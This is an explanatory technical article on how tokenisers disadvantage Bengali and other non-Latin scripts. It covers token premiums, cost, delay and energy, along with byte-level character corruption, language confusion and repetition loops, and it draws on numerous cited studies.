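One of Arimbur and colleagues' tests comes close to isolating the effect of script. They took 10,000 strings from the Bengali Wikipedia that native speakers had rewritten in Latin letters, so the language and the content stayed the same. Under GPT-4's tokeniser, the Latin version needed 0.32 times as many tokens as the Bengali one, which means a user could save about two thirds of the tokens by typing in Latin letters. Switching would save almost nothing with GPT-4o, where the ratio was 0.96, and would use more tokens with Sarvam-30B, where it was 1.37.

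In the widest audit, which covers about 200 languages, the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) ran the main AI developers' tokenisers on FLORES-200. LILT, a member company, says the coalition campaigns for equal treatment of languages. Infobae's *Usar IA en ciertos idiomas cuesta hasta 17 veces más* (2026) reports that the language needing the most tokens used between 2.7 and 17 times as many as the language needing the fewest, depending on the model. Among the 20 languages most common on the web, the ratio was 1.5 to 3.1 for nearly all models.

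These ratios are not premiums, because they compare the most expensive language with the cheapest rather than with English, and each depends on just two languages out of 200. CLEAR graded models by this ratio, giving Google's models a B for 5.1, Anthropic's a D for 9.3 and GPT-5 an F for 13.8. Yet GPT-5 came first on another of CLEAR's measures, with 78% of languages costing less than twice as much as the cheapest. GPT-5 has the same tokeniser as GPT-4o, under which Santali alone has a premium of nearly 14, so the F is probably due to one or a few badly served languages and is of very little use for judging how the model handles Bengali.

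Many small languages in Latin script get a discount, but not all do. Infobae reports that CLEAR considers the alphabet the decisive factor and says that even small languages in Latin script get a discount. Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with tone marks and dots, had the highest premium under GPT-4o's tokeniser in Roy and colleagues' audit, 2.37 against Bengali's 1.56. Their Yoruba text was a machine translation that no Yoruba speaker had fully checked, but Câmara found a higher premium, 3.14, in the Universal Declaration.

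### TinyLlama: reading a script as raw bytes

The premium can be much higher than two or three when a vocabulary contains almost nothing of a script. In *Efficiency Measured in English*, Pramod (2026) examined TinyLlama, a model small enough for cheap hardware. It uses Llama 2's byte-fallback tokeniser, with 32,000 entries. She ran it on 400 sentences in each of eleven scripts, from a collection in which the Indian-language text is machine-translated. The table shows seven of the scripts. Coverage is the share of a script's code points that have their own entry in the vocabulary.

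| Script | Coverage | Tokens per word | Fallback rate | Words that fit in 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin (English) | 50% | 1.34 | 0% | 1,528 |
| Devanagari | 30% | 6.67 | 9.6% | 307 |
| Bengali | 24% | 9.59 | 40.3% | 214 |
| Malayalam | 28% | 11.79 | 18.1% | 174 |
| Odia | 0% | 18.02 | 93.6% | 114 |
| Telugu | 1% | 21.04 | 91.2% | 97 |
| Kannada | 2% | 22.60 | 89.4% | 91 |

The vocabulary has no Odia letters, so every letter becomes three single-byte tokens, and a word should have as many tokens as bytes. The average Odia word has 18.1 bytes, and Pramod measured 18.02 tokens per word. The tokens that aren't raw bytes are spaces, digits and punctuation.

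Kannada has a slightly lower fallback rate than Odia but needs more tokens per word because its words are longer, at about 25 bytes each. Bengali falls in the middle. Its most common letters have their own vocabulary entries, but four in ten tokens are still single bytes.

The last column divides TinyLlama's context window, its limit of 2,048 tokens, by the number of tokens per word. The window holds 1,528 words of English, 214 of Bengali and 91 of Kannada, which is roughly one paragraph. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since 91 Kannada words express more than 91 English words, but a conversation in Kannada would still exceed the limit after a few exchanges.

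Developers may not notice any of this, because byte fallback never produces an unknown-token marker. If they check only for those markers, they will find that 0% of Odia tokens are unknown.

Unknown tokens can also make fertility look too good, as they probably did with T5's premium, so a fertility or premium is safe to interpret only alongside the fallback rate. Pramod also tested mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, which loses nearly every Odia word even though it averages just 1.10 tokens per Odia word, better than its 1.32 for English. Of those Odia tokens, 87.9% are unknown-token markers, or about 0.97 per word. TinyLlama uses 18 tokens per word but preserves the text. Câmara found the same problem with the Brazilian tokeniser Tucano and therefore left out its results for non-Latin scripts.

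MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages, had no fallback on any script and needed 1.45 tokens per Bengali word and 1.75 per Kannada word. It has a fifth as many parameters (learned numbers) as TinyLlama but a vocabulary six times as large. Pramod concludes that vocabulary, not model size, is the limit. This must be true of token counts, because a tokeniser works without the model, but Pramod did not test whether either model understands the text. MuRIL is also no substitute for TinyLlama, because it analyses text but can't write answers.

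Longer sequences also need more memory, because a model stores intermediate results for each token while it works, about 22 kilobytes per token in TinyLlama. At the measured numbers of tokens per word, a service that processes 32 sentences of 30 words at once would need roughly 29 megabytes for English and 490 for Kannada. (Pramod gives 52 megabytes for English, which doesn't fit her figure of 1.34 tokens per word.) She has not yet tested these calculations on a running system.

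### From a premium to price, delay and cut-off answers

Arimbur and colleagues imagine a customer support service in which an English chat uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At GPT-4o's November 2026 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each chat costs $0.002 for input and $0.004 for output, or $6 per thousand chats.

The table extends their example to Bengali, using the premiums of GPT-4o's and GPT-4's tokenisers. To show the effect of the premium alone, it keeps the price the same and assumes a writing speed of 50 tokens per second, a 128,000-token context window and a 500-token limit per answer.

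| | English | Bengali, premium 1.72 | Bengali, premium 5.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 800 | 1,376 | 4,720 |
| Answer tokens | 400 | 688 | 2,360 |
| Price per thousand chats | $6.00 | $10.32 | $35.40 |
| Time to write the answers | 8 seconds | 14 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Context window, in English-equivalent tokens | 128,000 | 74,400 | 21,700 |
| Share of a 400-token English answer that fits the limit | 100% | 73% | 21% |

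The last row assumes that each chat has a single answer. Developers often limit the number of tokens per answer to control costs, and the software stops the model at that limit. With a limit of 500 tokens, the English answer is complete, but the same answer in Bengali breaks off about three quarters of the way through, or after a fifth with the older tokeniser. A developer who chose the limit by testing in English might never see the problem.

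For 100,000 chats a month, Arimbur and colleagues put the cost at 56,640 rupees in English, about 97,300 in Bengali and 283,600 in Odia. These figures assume that the user and the model write in the same language, and that support chats have the same premium as the formal sentences in FLORES-200. Instructions that the developer writes once in English would cost the same for every user, which would narrow the gap. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the premium does. The same service in English costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam-105B, so a Bengali user of the Sarvam model would pay far less than an English user of GPT-4o.

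The delay grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the answer. *The Token Tax* (2025) calculates that a two-second response takes four seconds when fertility, the average number of tokens per word, doubles.

The same paper estimates that training a large Llama model costs $105 million in English and $420 million in a language with twice the fertility. That fourfold increase is probably too high. Serval points out that only attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the text's length, and attention is only part of the computation.

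Long conversations widen the gap in absolute terms, because many applications resend the whole history with every message. Serval simulated a task that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each turn. With a premium of 1.41, which French has under Gemma 3's tokeniser, a window of 128,000 tokens is full at turn 19 instead of turn 26. With Bengali's premium of 1.72, it would be full at turn 15. Some providers also charge more for long inputs. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. The French conversation crosses that threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French message costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, although the premium is still 1.41.

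### Bills from real conversations

A premium gives the difference in cost only if the model gives the same answer in both languages, and in practice it may write more or less. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) calculates costs from the token counts of actual conversations in English and 29 other languages, most of them European. The median language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower on the tasks. All 29 languages cost more than English on GPT-5.4, and all but Chinese did on Claude Opus 4.8.

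A bill can be much higher than the premium alone would suggest. The median model cost 2.2 times as much in Irish as in English, but one model, Apertus, cost 15 times as much. Irish uses the Latin alphabet, and no Latin-script language in Câmara's audit had a premium above 5.5 under any tokeniser. Splitting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the factor of 15. Apertus probably also wrote much longer answers or took more turns.

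### Energy

Energy figures also mix these causes. In a study for the conference Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, Naihao Deng of the University of Michigan and colleagues measured the energy that models used for the same tasks in different languages. According to Rediff, Hindi took about eight times as much energy as English, Bengali over 15 times, Tibetan 180 times and Southern Pashto 188 times. The researchers attribute the higher energy use to higher token counts.

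In Deng's figures, the task took 8.5 times as much energy in Hindi as in English (141,771 joules compared with 16,762). Each token took 0.20 joules in Hindi and 0.10 in English. Dividing the totals by the energy per token gives roughly 709,000 tokens for Hindi and 168,000 for English. Hindi therefore took more energy both because it needed about 4.2 times as many tokens and because each token used about twice as much energy.

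How much of the 4.2 comes from the tokeniser depends on the model. In Serval's audit, Hindi's premium is 4.56 with Qwen3's tokeniser, which would be enough to explain the whole 4.2. With Gemma 3's tokeniser it is only 1.34, so to reach 4.2 the model would have had to process about three times as much content in Hindi, for instance by writing longer answers or repeating itself. The doubled energy per token is a separate effect. Longer answers are one possible reason for it, because writing a token usually takes more energy than reading one.

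For the most extreme languages, splitting can explain only a small part of the difference. Serval found premiums of 10 to 14 for Tibetan and a few other languages under the least suitable tokenisers. Even a premium of 14 would leave a factor of about 13 unexplained in Tibetan's 180. Bengali's 15 is more than twice the highest Bengali premium in Câmara's audit, which was 6.90 under the tokeniser of Pythia, a 2023 model.

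Wrong answers increase the energy used per correct answer. The models got 75.9% of the Hindi tasks right and 94.6% of the English ones. If both languages had the same number of tasks, a correct answer took about 10.5 times as much energy in Hindi as in English, compared with 8.5 times when wrong answers are also counted.

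## How does a model come to write broken or wrong characters?

Bengali text from a model can contain errors that rarely occur in English, such as a question mark in a black diamond, a Hindi letter in the middle of a Bengali word, or a sentence that switches to another language. These are all forms of script corruption, but they have different causes.

| Failure | What a reader might see instead of ক | Valid UTF-8? |
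|---|---|---|
| Invalid bytes | � | No |
| Wrong character | The Bengali letter খ or the Devanagari letter क | Yes |
| Wrong script or language | Whole words in Hindi, English or Chinese | Yes |

The symbol � is the replacement character, U+FFFD, which software displays when it meets bytes that it cannot decode.

When a model writes a character in pieces, one wrong piece can produce invalid bytes or a different character. Fluent text in the wrong script needs another explanation, since a model can write it entirely in whole-word tokens.

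### What one wrong byte does

The Bengali letter ক (*ka*) has the code point U+0995 and the bytes E0 A6 95. Changing a single byte can have very different results:

| Bytes | Result |
|---|---|
| E0 A6 95 | ক, Bengali *ka* |
| E0 A6 96 | খ, Bengali *kha* |
| E0 A4 95 | क, Devanagari *ka* |
| E0 B2 95 | ಕ, Kannada *ka* |
| E0 A7 95 | A valid code point to which Unicode assigns no character |
| E0 95 95 | Invalid, because the byte after E0 must lie between A0 and BF |
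| E0 A6 E0 | Invalid, because a new character starts before the old one ends |

The Unicode blocks of the main Indian scripts list their letters in the same order. In UTF-8, *ka* therefore starts with the byte E0 and ends with 95 in all of them, and only the middle byte differs between Bengali, Devanagari and Kannada. A model that writes the Bengali ক byte by byte can produce the Devanagari क instead by getting one byte wrong, and a validity check will not detect the error because the result is still valid UTF-8.

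The same thing happens outside Indian scripts. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to single-byte tokens, reports a superscript that came out as a currency symbol with the same first byte.

After E0 A6, the first two bytes of ক, a trained model is more likely to write a wrong letter than an invalid sequence, because in training text the next byte is always between 80 and BF. A random wrong byte would usually make the sequence invalid, since of the 255 possible wrong values, 63 give another valid code point and 192 do not.

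Small error rates add up over a passage. Suppose a model writes single bytes, and each byte has the same, independent chance *e* of being wrong. A Bengali passage of 100 code points, leaving out spaces, has 300 bytes, so the chance that it has no errors is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. For 100 English letters, which take 100 bytes, the chance is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰.

| Assumed error rate per byte | Flawless Bengali passage | Flawless English passage |
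|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 36.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74.1% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.0% | 99.0% |

These rates are only illustrations, and it is unrealistic to assume the same rate for every byte. The first byte of a Bengali letter is always E0, so a model should rarely get it wrong, while the last byte carries most of the information about which letter it is.

The table also doesn't prove that splitting causes more errors overall. A model that writes whole letters and gets 3 letters in 1,000 wrong has the same 74% chance of a flawless passage as one that gets 1 byte in 1,000 wrong. Splitting lowers that chance only if it raises the error rate per letter, which has to be tested by experiment. But it does make invalid bytes possible, which a model can't produce when it writes whole letters.

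### Why the possibility remains after training

Firestone and colleagues proved that any vocabulary with at least one invalid token can produce invalid text, because a model may choose any token at any step. If the vocabulary contains the incomplete token E0 A6, for example, the model can write it and stop, or write it twice in a row, and neither result is valid UTF-8.

The theorem applies to byte fallback as well as byte-level BPE, because byte fallback reserves 256 single-byte tokens, and half of them are invalid UTF-8 on their own. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, but some vocabularies include tokens for them too.

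More training can make invalid text very rare but cannot rule it out, because the proof that it can occur depends only on the vocabulary. The theorem does not show how often invalid text occurs. To rule it out, developers need either a vocabulary of whole characters, which would leave some characters without a token, or software that blocks tokens that would make the text invalid as the model writes.

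### When the bytes are right but the display is wrong

A reader can see the replacement character � even when the model has made no mistake. Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, and some programs have decoded each token separately. If the tokeniser splits ক into two tokens, E0 A6 and 95, neither can be decoded alone, so the reader sees two replacement characters. Decoding the three bytes together gives ক.

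Decoding UTF-8 is not a homomorphism, meaning that decoding two pieces and joining the results can give something different from joining the pieces first and then decoding. Firestone and colleagues prove this as a separate theorem. With English text the two orders give the same result, because every letter is a single byte, so a programmer who tests only in English won't notice the difference.

This caused missing and garbled characters in text streamed by Hugging Face's software for running language models, a fault that a user reported in 2023. Three similar programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, had the same problem for the same reason.

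The usual fix is to hold back unfinished characters. After each new token, the program decodes the recent tokens together and compares the result with the previous one. If the text has grown and does not end in a replacement character, the program displays the new part. Otherwise it waits for the next token. With ক, it would wait after E0 A6 and display the letter once 95 arrived.

Holding back a token that ends partway through a character works only as long as the program keeps the original tokens. Firestone and colleagues show this with the *Rigveda* word अग्निमीळे, which is split into twelve tokens. The fifth contains a whole virama and the first two bytes of the letter न. If a program decodes the first five tokens this way, it displays अग and holds back the fifth. If another program then decodes the remaining seven separately, the last byte of न is not a valid character by itself and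 becomes �, so the virama and न are both lost.

Deleting the � makes the error harder to notice, because it leaves अगिमीळे, which looks like an ordinary word. The Unicode standard strongly discourages silently ignoring invalid bytes, since joining the text on either side can change its meaning.

Other software crashes. SynCode, a program that forces a model's output to follow a grammar, checked characters instead of bytes and crashed on all 100 examples in a test that asked for an emoji. After Firestone and colleagues changed it to check bytes, it crashed on none, although the model chose the right emoji only 62% of the time.

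A � on the screen can come from the model or from the software that displays its output. If decoding all the tokens together gives correct text, the display software is at fault.

### How well a small model learned to spell characters

Moon and colleagues trained a model with 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens to find out how often the model itself causes the error. The text was 10% English, 30% Japanese, 30% Korean and 30% Chinese. The vocabulary had only 8,000 entries, so the tokeniser often used byte fallback. Single-byte tokens made up 22.7% of the training text overall and 56.1% of the Chinese.

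They checked the output with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one byte at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. It starts at a character boundary. When it reads E0, it moves to a state that requires two more bytes, and it returns to the boundary after reading them. If a byte is not allowed in the current state, the automaton enters an error state and stays there. The text is valid if the automaton finishes at a character boundary.

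Strict validity gives a text 1 if it passes this test and 0 if it doesn't. Moon and colleagues mostly report a more generous measure, partial-credit validity:

partial credit = (bytes in complete characters + progress × bytes in the last, unfinished character) ÷ all bytes

The five bytes E0 A6 95 E0 A6 are a complete ক followed by the first two of another letter's three bytes. The bytes of ক count in full and the other two count for two thirds each, so the score is (3 + ⅔ × 2) ÷ 5, or 87%, whereas strict validity is 0.

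In their first test, the model received only the opening bytes of a character that was missing from the vocabulary and had to continue. The results at the end of training depended heavily on the measure:

| How common the character was in training | Partial credit | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 96.2% | 50.5% |
| Uncommon | 95.6% | 32.5% |
| Rare | 95.3% | 30.2% |
| Never seen | 87.0% | 33.3% |

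An application needs strictly valid text, so the partial-credit figures greatly overstate reliability. But the strict figures don't mean that half or more of the model's ordinary text would be corrupt, because the test begins in the middle of a character, with no sentence around it, and a text counts as a failure even if its only fault is stopping before its last character is complete.

The researchers also compared validity with perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. On this test, perplexity settled after 2.1 billion tokens and partial-credit validity after 4.2 billion, so a developer who watched only perplexity might think the model had learned to write valid characters when it hadn't. When the model had a sentence as context, however, validity settled first. Even 4.2 billion tokens is only about a twentieth of this small model's training.

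The second test was closer to normal use. The model received a sentence up to a missing character, along with the first part of that character's code, and had to complete the code. It wrote the right character in 60.30% of cases. Most of its output was well-formed UTF-8, so it had learned the rules of the encoding better than it had learned which character belonged in the sentence. Gemini 3 Pro generated the sentences and no person checked that they made sense, which may have made the right character harder to guess in some cases.

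Moon and colleagues examined 51 failures in which the model gave the correct ending a higher probability than the ending it wrote. This can happen because the software picked the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable sequence. In all 51, the wrong byte was one that can continue a character. After some first bytes, the model always wrote the same second byte. It wrote 80 after E3 in all eight cases and 97 after EC in all four. The model had learned which byte usually came next, but did not adjust for the character the sentence required.

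In an even clearer case, Moon and colleagues gave the model the first byte of 43 different four-byte Chinese characters, and it produced the bytes of the same two-hearts emoji every time. That emoji was the only four-byte character in its training data.

A similar habit could explain Devanagari letters in Bengali text. If a model has seen much more Hindi than Bengali, it will usually have seen the byte A4 after E0, and if it relies on that pattern, it will write क instead of ক. This is only a conjecture, because Moon and colleagues did not train or test their model on any Indian script.

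They also ran the tests on ten publicly available models. Five of them appear here beside the small model, with scores averaged over several test conditions:

| Model | Partial credit | Strict | Right character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own model, 0.4B parameters | 93.5% | 39.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 98.4% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 96.0% | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 97.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
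| Gemma 3, 4B | 100% | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 99.7% | 89.8% | 0.5% |

Large vocabularies are likely to have whole tokens for many of the tested characters, so models with such vocabularies, including Qwen 3.5, seldom or never saw those characters as separate bytes in training. Half a character is therefore an unnatural prompt for Qwen 3.5, and its result does not show that it can hardly write Chinese. The top three models in the table have small vocabularies, so they were trained to write more characters byte by byte. Moon and colleagues also suggest this as the reason for these models' better scores.

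They also describe the pattern as an advantage of byte-fallback tokenisers over byte-level ones. That is doubtful, because they count Llama 3.2 as a byte-fallback model and Gemma 3 as a byte-level one, while Firestone and colleagues classify both families the other way round. Under Firestone and colleagues' classification, the byte-fallback models include Gemma 3, which scored zero.

A tokeniser with a large vocabulary can still split Bengali characters into pieces. Llama 3's average Bengali token is shorter than a letter, so the model has had plenty of training in predicting pieces, provided that its training data included enough Bengali. None of these tests measures how often it predicts them incorrectly.

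In *Bit-level BPE*, Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025) trained even smaller models, with 65 million parameters, to translate using Llama 2's tokeniser. From Japanese into Korean, about 30% of the translated test sentences (1,522 of 5,000) contained bytes that could not be decoded. When they divided the bits of each character into pieces of different lengths, the number fell to 121. From English into Japanese, it fell from 136 to 0.

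The models were similar in size and the sentences were the same, so the way characters were divided clearly affected how often the output was broken. However, the models were tiny and translated poorly. More than half of the outputs from English into Chinese were empty, which helps explain why only 33 could not be decoded.

### The same phrase, split differently

Larger models can also have trouble with incomplete tokens. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could repeat phrases made from two incomplete tokens that complete each other but rarely or never occur together.

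For example, the tokeniser splits the phrase サーミ能 in the middle of the Japanese character ミ, whose bytes are E3 83 9F. The first token contains サー and the bytes E3 83, and the second contains 9F and the Chinese character 能. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 incomplete tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000, and they can form about 71,000 pairs that a user could type. Jang and colleagues chose pairs that mix two scripts because these are very unlikely to occur in training text.

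Tokens that a model has hardly seen in training can cause strange behaviour by themselves. To rule this out, the researchers used only the better-trained half of each vocabulary and compared each pair with a pair of complete tokens that had received about as much training. They used four differently worded prompts to ask each model to repeat each phrase, and counted a failure only if the model got the phrase wrong all four times.

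They then repeated the test on the same characters, but split the incomplete pairs by hand into サー, ミ and 能 so that no character was cut.

| Model | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Pairs of complete tokens | Same phrases as the first column, no character cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
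| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The percentages are failure rates, based on 71 phrases for Mistral-Nemo and 100 for each of the others. Failures fell in four of the five models with the hand-made split, by 98% in Mistral-Nemo. This happened even though the split should have put the models at a disadvantage, because it uses more tokens and creates a sequence that the tokeniser would never produce. The drop is good evidence that the incomplete tokens, rather than the odd phrases, caused most of the failures in those four models.

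Nobody has explained why Command-R is an exception. All of its phrases contained Hebrew, and 81 of them combined Hebrew with Korean. The researchers tried 38 Hebrew and Korean phrases on Llama 3.1, where the hand-made split reduced failures from 32 to 20, so the combination of scripts is probably not the reason. Command-R also has about twice as many vocabulary entries as the other models, but the researchers had no way to test whether that mattered.

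Jang and colleagues think that an incomplete token is hard to interpret without its usual neighbours. For instance, the bytes E0 A6 can begin any of 64 code points. In normal Bengali text, the token after E0 A6 is one that the model has seen there many times, so these failure rates apply to phrases designed to cause trouble, not to ordinary Bengali. An attacker could design such a phrase, for example as a username that an automated moderator cannot repeat.

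### Fluent text in the wrong script

A model may also write well-formed characters in the wrong language. Researchers call this language confusion, which *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines as answering in a language other than the one the user asked for, or switching languages mid-reply.

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models write characters from the wrong script when translating from English into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counted as an error. The figures below are the percentages of responses with at least one wrong-script character.

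| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 12.1% |

The two Qwen3 models have the same tokeniser, yet the smaller one wrote Latin letters more than twice as often, so something besides the tokeniser must affect the error rate. In a typical error, the English word "yard" appears in a Korean sentence in place of its Korean equivalent, 마당, a substitution that a series of wrong bytes can't explain.

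The counts depend on how each study defines an error. A Latin letter in a Korean text may belong to a product name or a piece of code, which is why Zhang and colleagues restricted their test sentences. *TLPO* (2026), a study of training against language confusion, uses one setting that treats any unwanted English as confusion and another that does not penalise it.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the points where Qwen3-8B switched language. At 57% of them, the wrong-language token had the highest probability, so random sampling was not the main cause. Always choosing the most probable token reduced the share of responses with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. But a token in the right language was among the three most probable in 99% of cases.

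Part of the reason lies in how the model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as one list of numbers, or vector, and has another vector for every entry in its vocabulary. The score of a token is:

score = length of the text's vector × length of the token's vector × cosine of the angle between them

The cosine measures how well the token fits the text. Suppose that a Thai token has a cosine of 0.50 and a vector length of 1.0, while an English token has a cosine of 0.48 and a vector length of 1.1. The length of the text's vector is the same for both, so we can compare them by multiplying each token's cosine by its length. This gives 0.50 for the Thai token and 0.528 for the English token, so the English token scores higher although it fits less well.

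In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common languages. Zhang and colleagues point out that this difference in length cannot explain all language confusion, because models also mix English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have long vectors.

A rare script can have this disadvantage even if the tokeniser never splits its characters. Splitting might make the problem worse, but this experiment did not test that.

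Tokenisers handle Latin script best, but models can still fail when asked to write other languages in it. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, asked models to write Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters. Gemini included Telugu script in 16.9% of its Telugu responses, and Qwen answered only in English in 16.2% of the Kannada cases. Difficulty spelling the requested script in bytes cannot explain either failure, because each requested letter takes only one byte.

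Speech recognition produces some of the most extreme cases. In *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, Rahman (2026) measured the script fidelity rate, which is the share of characters in a transcript that belong to the right script, excluding spaces and punctuation. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 scored 0.7% on Bengali. It wrote almost everything in Devanagari, although Rahman had set the language to Bengali.

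Nearly every letter in the transcript was Devanagari, so occasional byte errors probably don't explain it. Changing one byte can turn the Bengali ক into the Devanagari क, but occasional errors of this kind would leave only scattered Devanagari letters in a Bengali text. Rahman thinks the larger Whisper models treat Indian speech as Hindi.

The smallest version of Gemma 4 was easier to correct. When asked only to transcribe Urdu speech in its original language, it wrote mostly in Devanagari and scored 6.5%. When the prompt named the language and the script, it scored 97.0%. The tokeniser was the same both times, so the first score was low because the model used the wrong script, even though it could write Urdu script.

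A transcript can have a high script fidelity rate and still be bad, because the rate doesn't detect wrong letters within the right script. A UTF-8 validity check detects even less, since a transcript of Bengali speech written entirely in Devanagari would pass.

### Western digits in Bengali land records

The cause of wrong characters can be unclear, even in Bengali documents full of unusual characters. For *KhatianDoc*, Hasan, Ratul and colleagues (2026) collected 107 handwritten land records from Munshiganj in Bangladesh and asked six models to copy out details such as plot numbers and ownership shares. The instructions and the records both used Bengali digits, but GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits for 97 of the 107 records. Each of the other five models used Bengali digits at least 90% of the time.

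GPT-4o Mini may have replaced Bengali digits with Western ones because it had learned to convert digits to a standard form. The task's request for output in JSON, a data format that programs read, may have prompted this, but Hasan and colleagues did not test the idea. A byte error is a poor explanation, because the Bengali digit ১ has the bytes E0 A7 A7 and the Western digit 1 is the single byte 31, so changing one byte cannot turn one into the other. Heavy splitting is also a poor explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept to Bengali digits throughout even though its tokeniser has a Bengali premium of about 5, compared with about 1.7 for the tokeniser that GPT-4o Mini shares with GPT-4o.

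A Western digit does not necessarily mean that the model misread the record. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct plot number in Western digits counted as wrong.

The same records contain old signs for fractions of a plot, which have code points from U+09F4 to U+09F9. Hasan and colleagues know of no tokeniser with entries for them, so a model would have to spell them in bytes. In 95 tests with pictures of these signs, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the Bengali rupee mark 11 times. The rupee mark is E0 A7 B2 and the fraction signs run from E0 A7 B4 to E0 A7 B9, so an error in the last byte alone could produce it. But the model might also have failed to recognise the handwriting and written a more familiar sign instead. Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced one of the signs with ordinary digits and a slash, ১/২, which no single wrong byte could produce. Asking the models to copy the same signs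 exactly from typed text would help separate reading errors from spelling errors.

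## Why does a model get stuck repeating a symbol or phrase?

Language models sometimes repeat a symbol, word or sentence until the software cuts them off. They do this in English too, so split characters cannot be the basic cause. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave the opening of an encyclopedia article about a lunar crater to a model whose tokens were whole English words. The model wrote that the crater lay on the edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence until it reached its limit.

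### Each repetition makes the next more likely

A model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. After "I love oranges. I love", the word "oranges" is usually more probable than it was after the first "I love", perhaps because the model has learned to copy whatever followed the same words earlier. Each copy then makes another copy more likely, an effect known as self-reinforcement.

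To measure how repetition affects a model's predictions, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times and fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters. After one repetition, more than 90% of the words had become more probable. The average probability rose with further repetitions, then levelled off. The effect also appeared with random words, but it was weaker than with real sentences.

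The researchers also trained the model to lower the probability of a sentence each time it recurred. The model then repeated itself less, which is good evidence that self-reinforcement helps cause loops. Large models show this effect too. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that ten repetitions made a sentence much more probable in every large language model tested, and that a single repeated token was enough to start the effect.

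Suppose that a model has just written a phrase, and that its chance of writing the phrase again rises with each copy. The figures are invented:

| Copies so far | Chance of another copy | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 70% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.05% |
| 5 or more | 99% | 0.945% |

About one phrase in 106 reaches five copies. If the chance of another copy stayed at 5%, only about one in 160,000 would. Once a phrase reaches five copies, the model has only a 1% chance of leaving the loop after each copy, so it writes 99 more on average.

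These figures assume that the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, the model cannot leave the loop by chance, and the loop continues as long as copying is the most probable option. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) confirms that random draws weaken self-reinforcement.

A model normally ends its answer by writing a special end token. In a loop, it rarely or never writes that token, so the output runs to the length limit. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that transcribe scanned documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. One looping request could nearly double the computing time and cost of a whole set of requests, because it occupied memory that the others needed.

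### Why a loop can look like good text

Developers often judge text by its perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the token probabilities)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 have a perplexity of about 4. A loop where every token has a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.01, close to the best possible score of 1. Adding a loop to a text therefore improves the text's score. If 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 4 are followed by 900 looping ones, the whole text has a perplexity of 1.16.

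A filter that rejects text with high perplexity would let this loop through. Rejecting text with very low perplexity would catch it, but would also remove good text. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) looked for runs of at least six tokens in which the model gave every token a probability of 0.9 or more. Some were repetitions, but others were standard phrases or passages that the model had memorised. When they made sampling favour probable tokens more strongly, such runs became much more common and the text became more repetitive.

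Perplexity on a test set can also miss loops because developers usually measure it on text written by people, so the model always sees correct text before each token it predicts. A loop starts when the model has to continue from its own output, which this test doesn't require.

### How splitting could add to the problem

Splitting could make loops more likely in at least four ways. Researchers have tested parts of the reasoning behind them, but no experiment described here isolates any of the four in Bengali.

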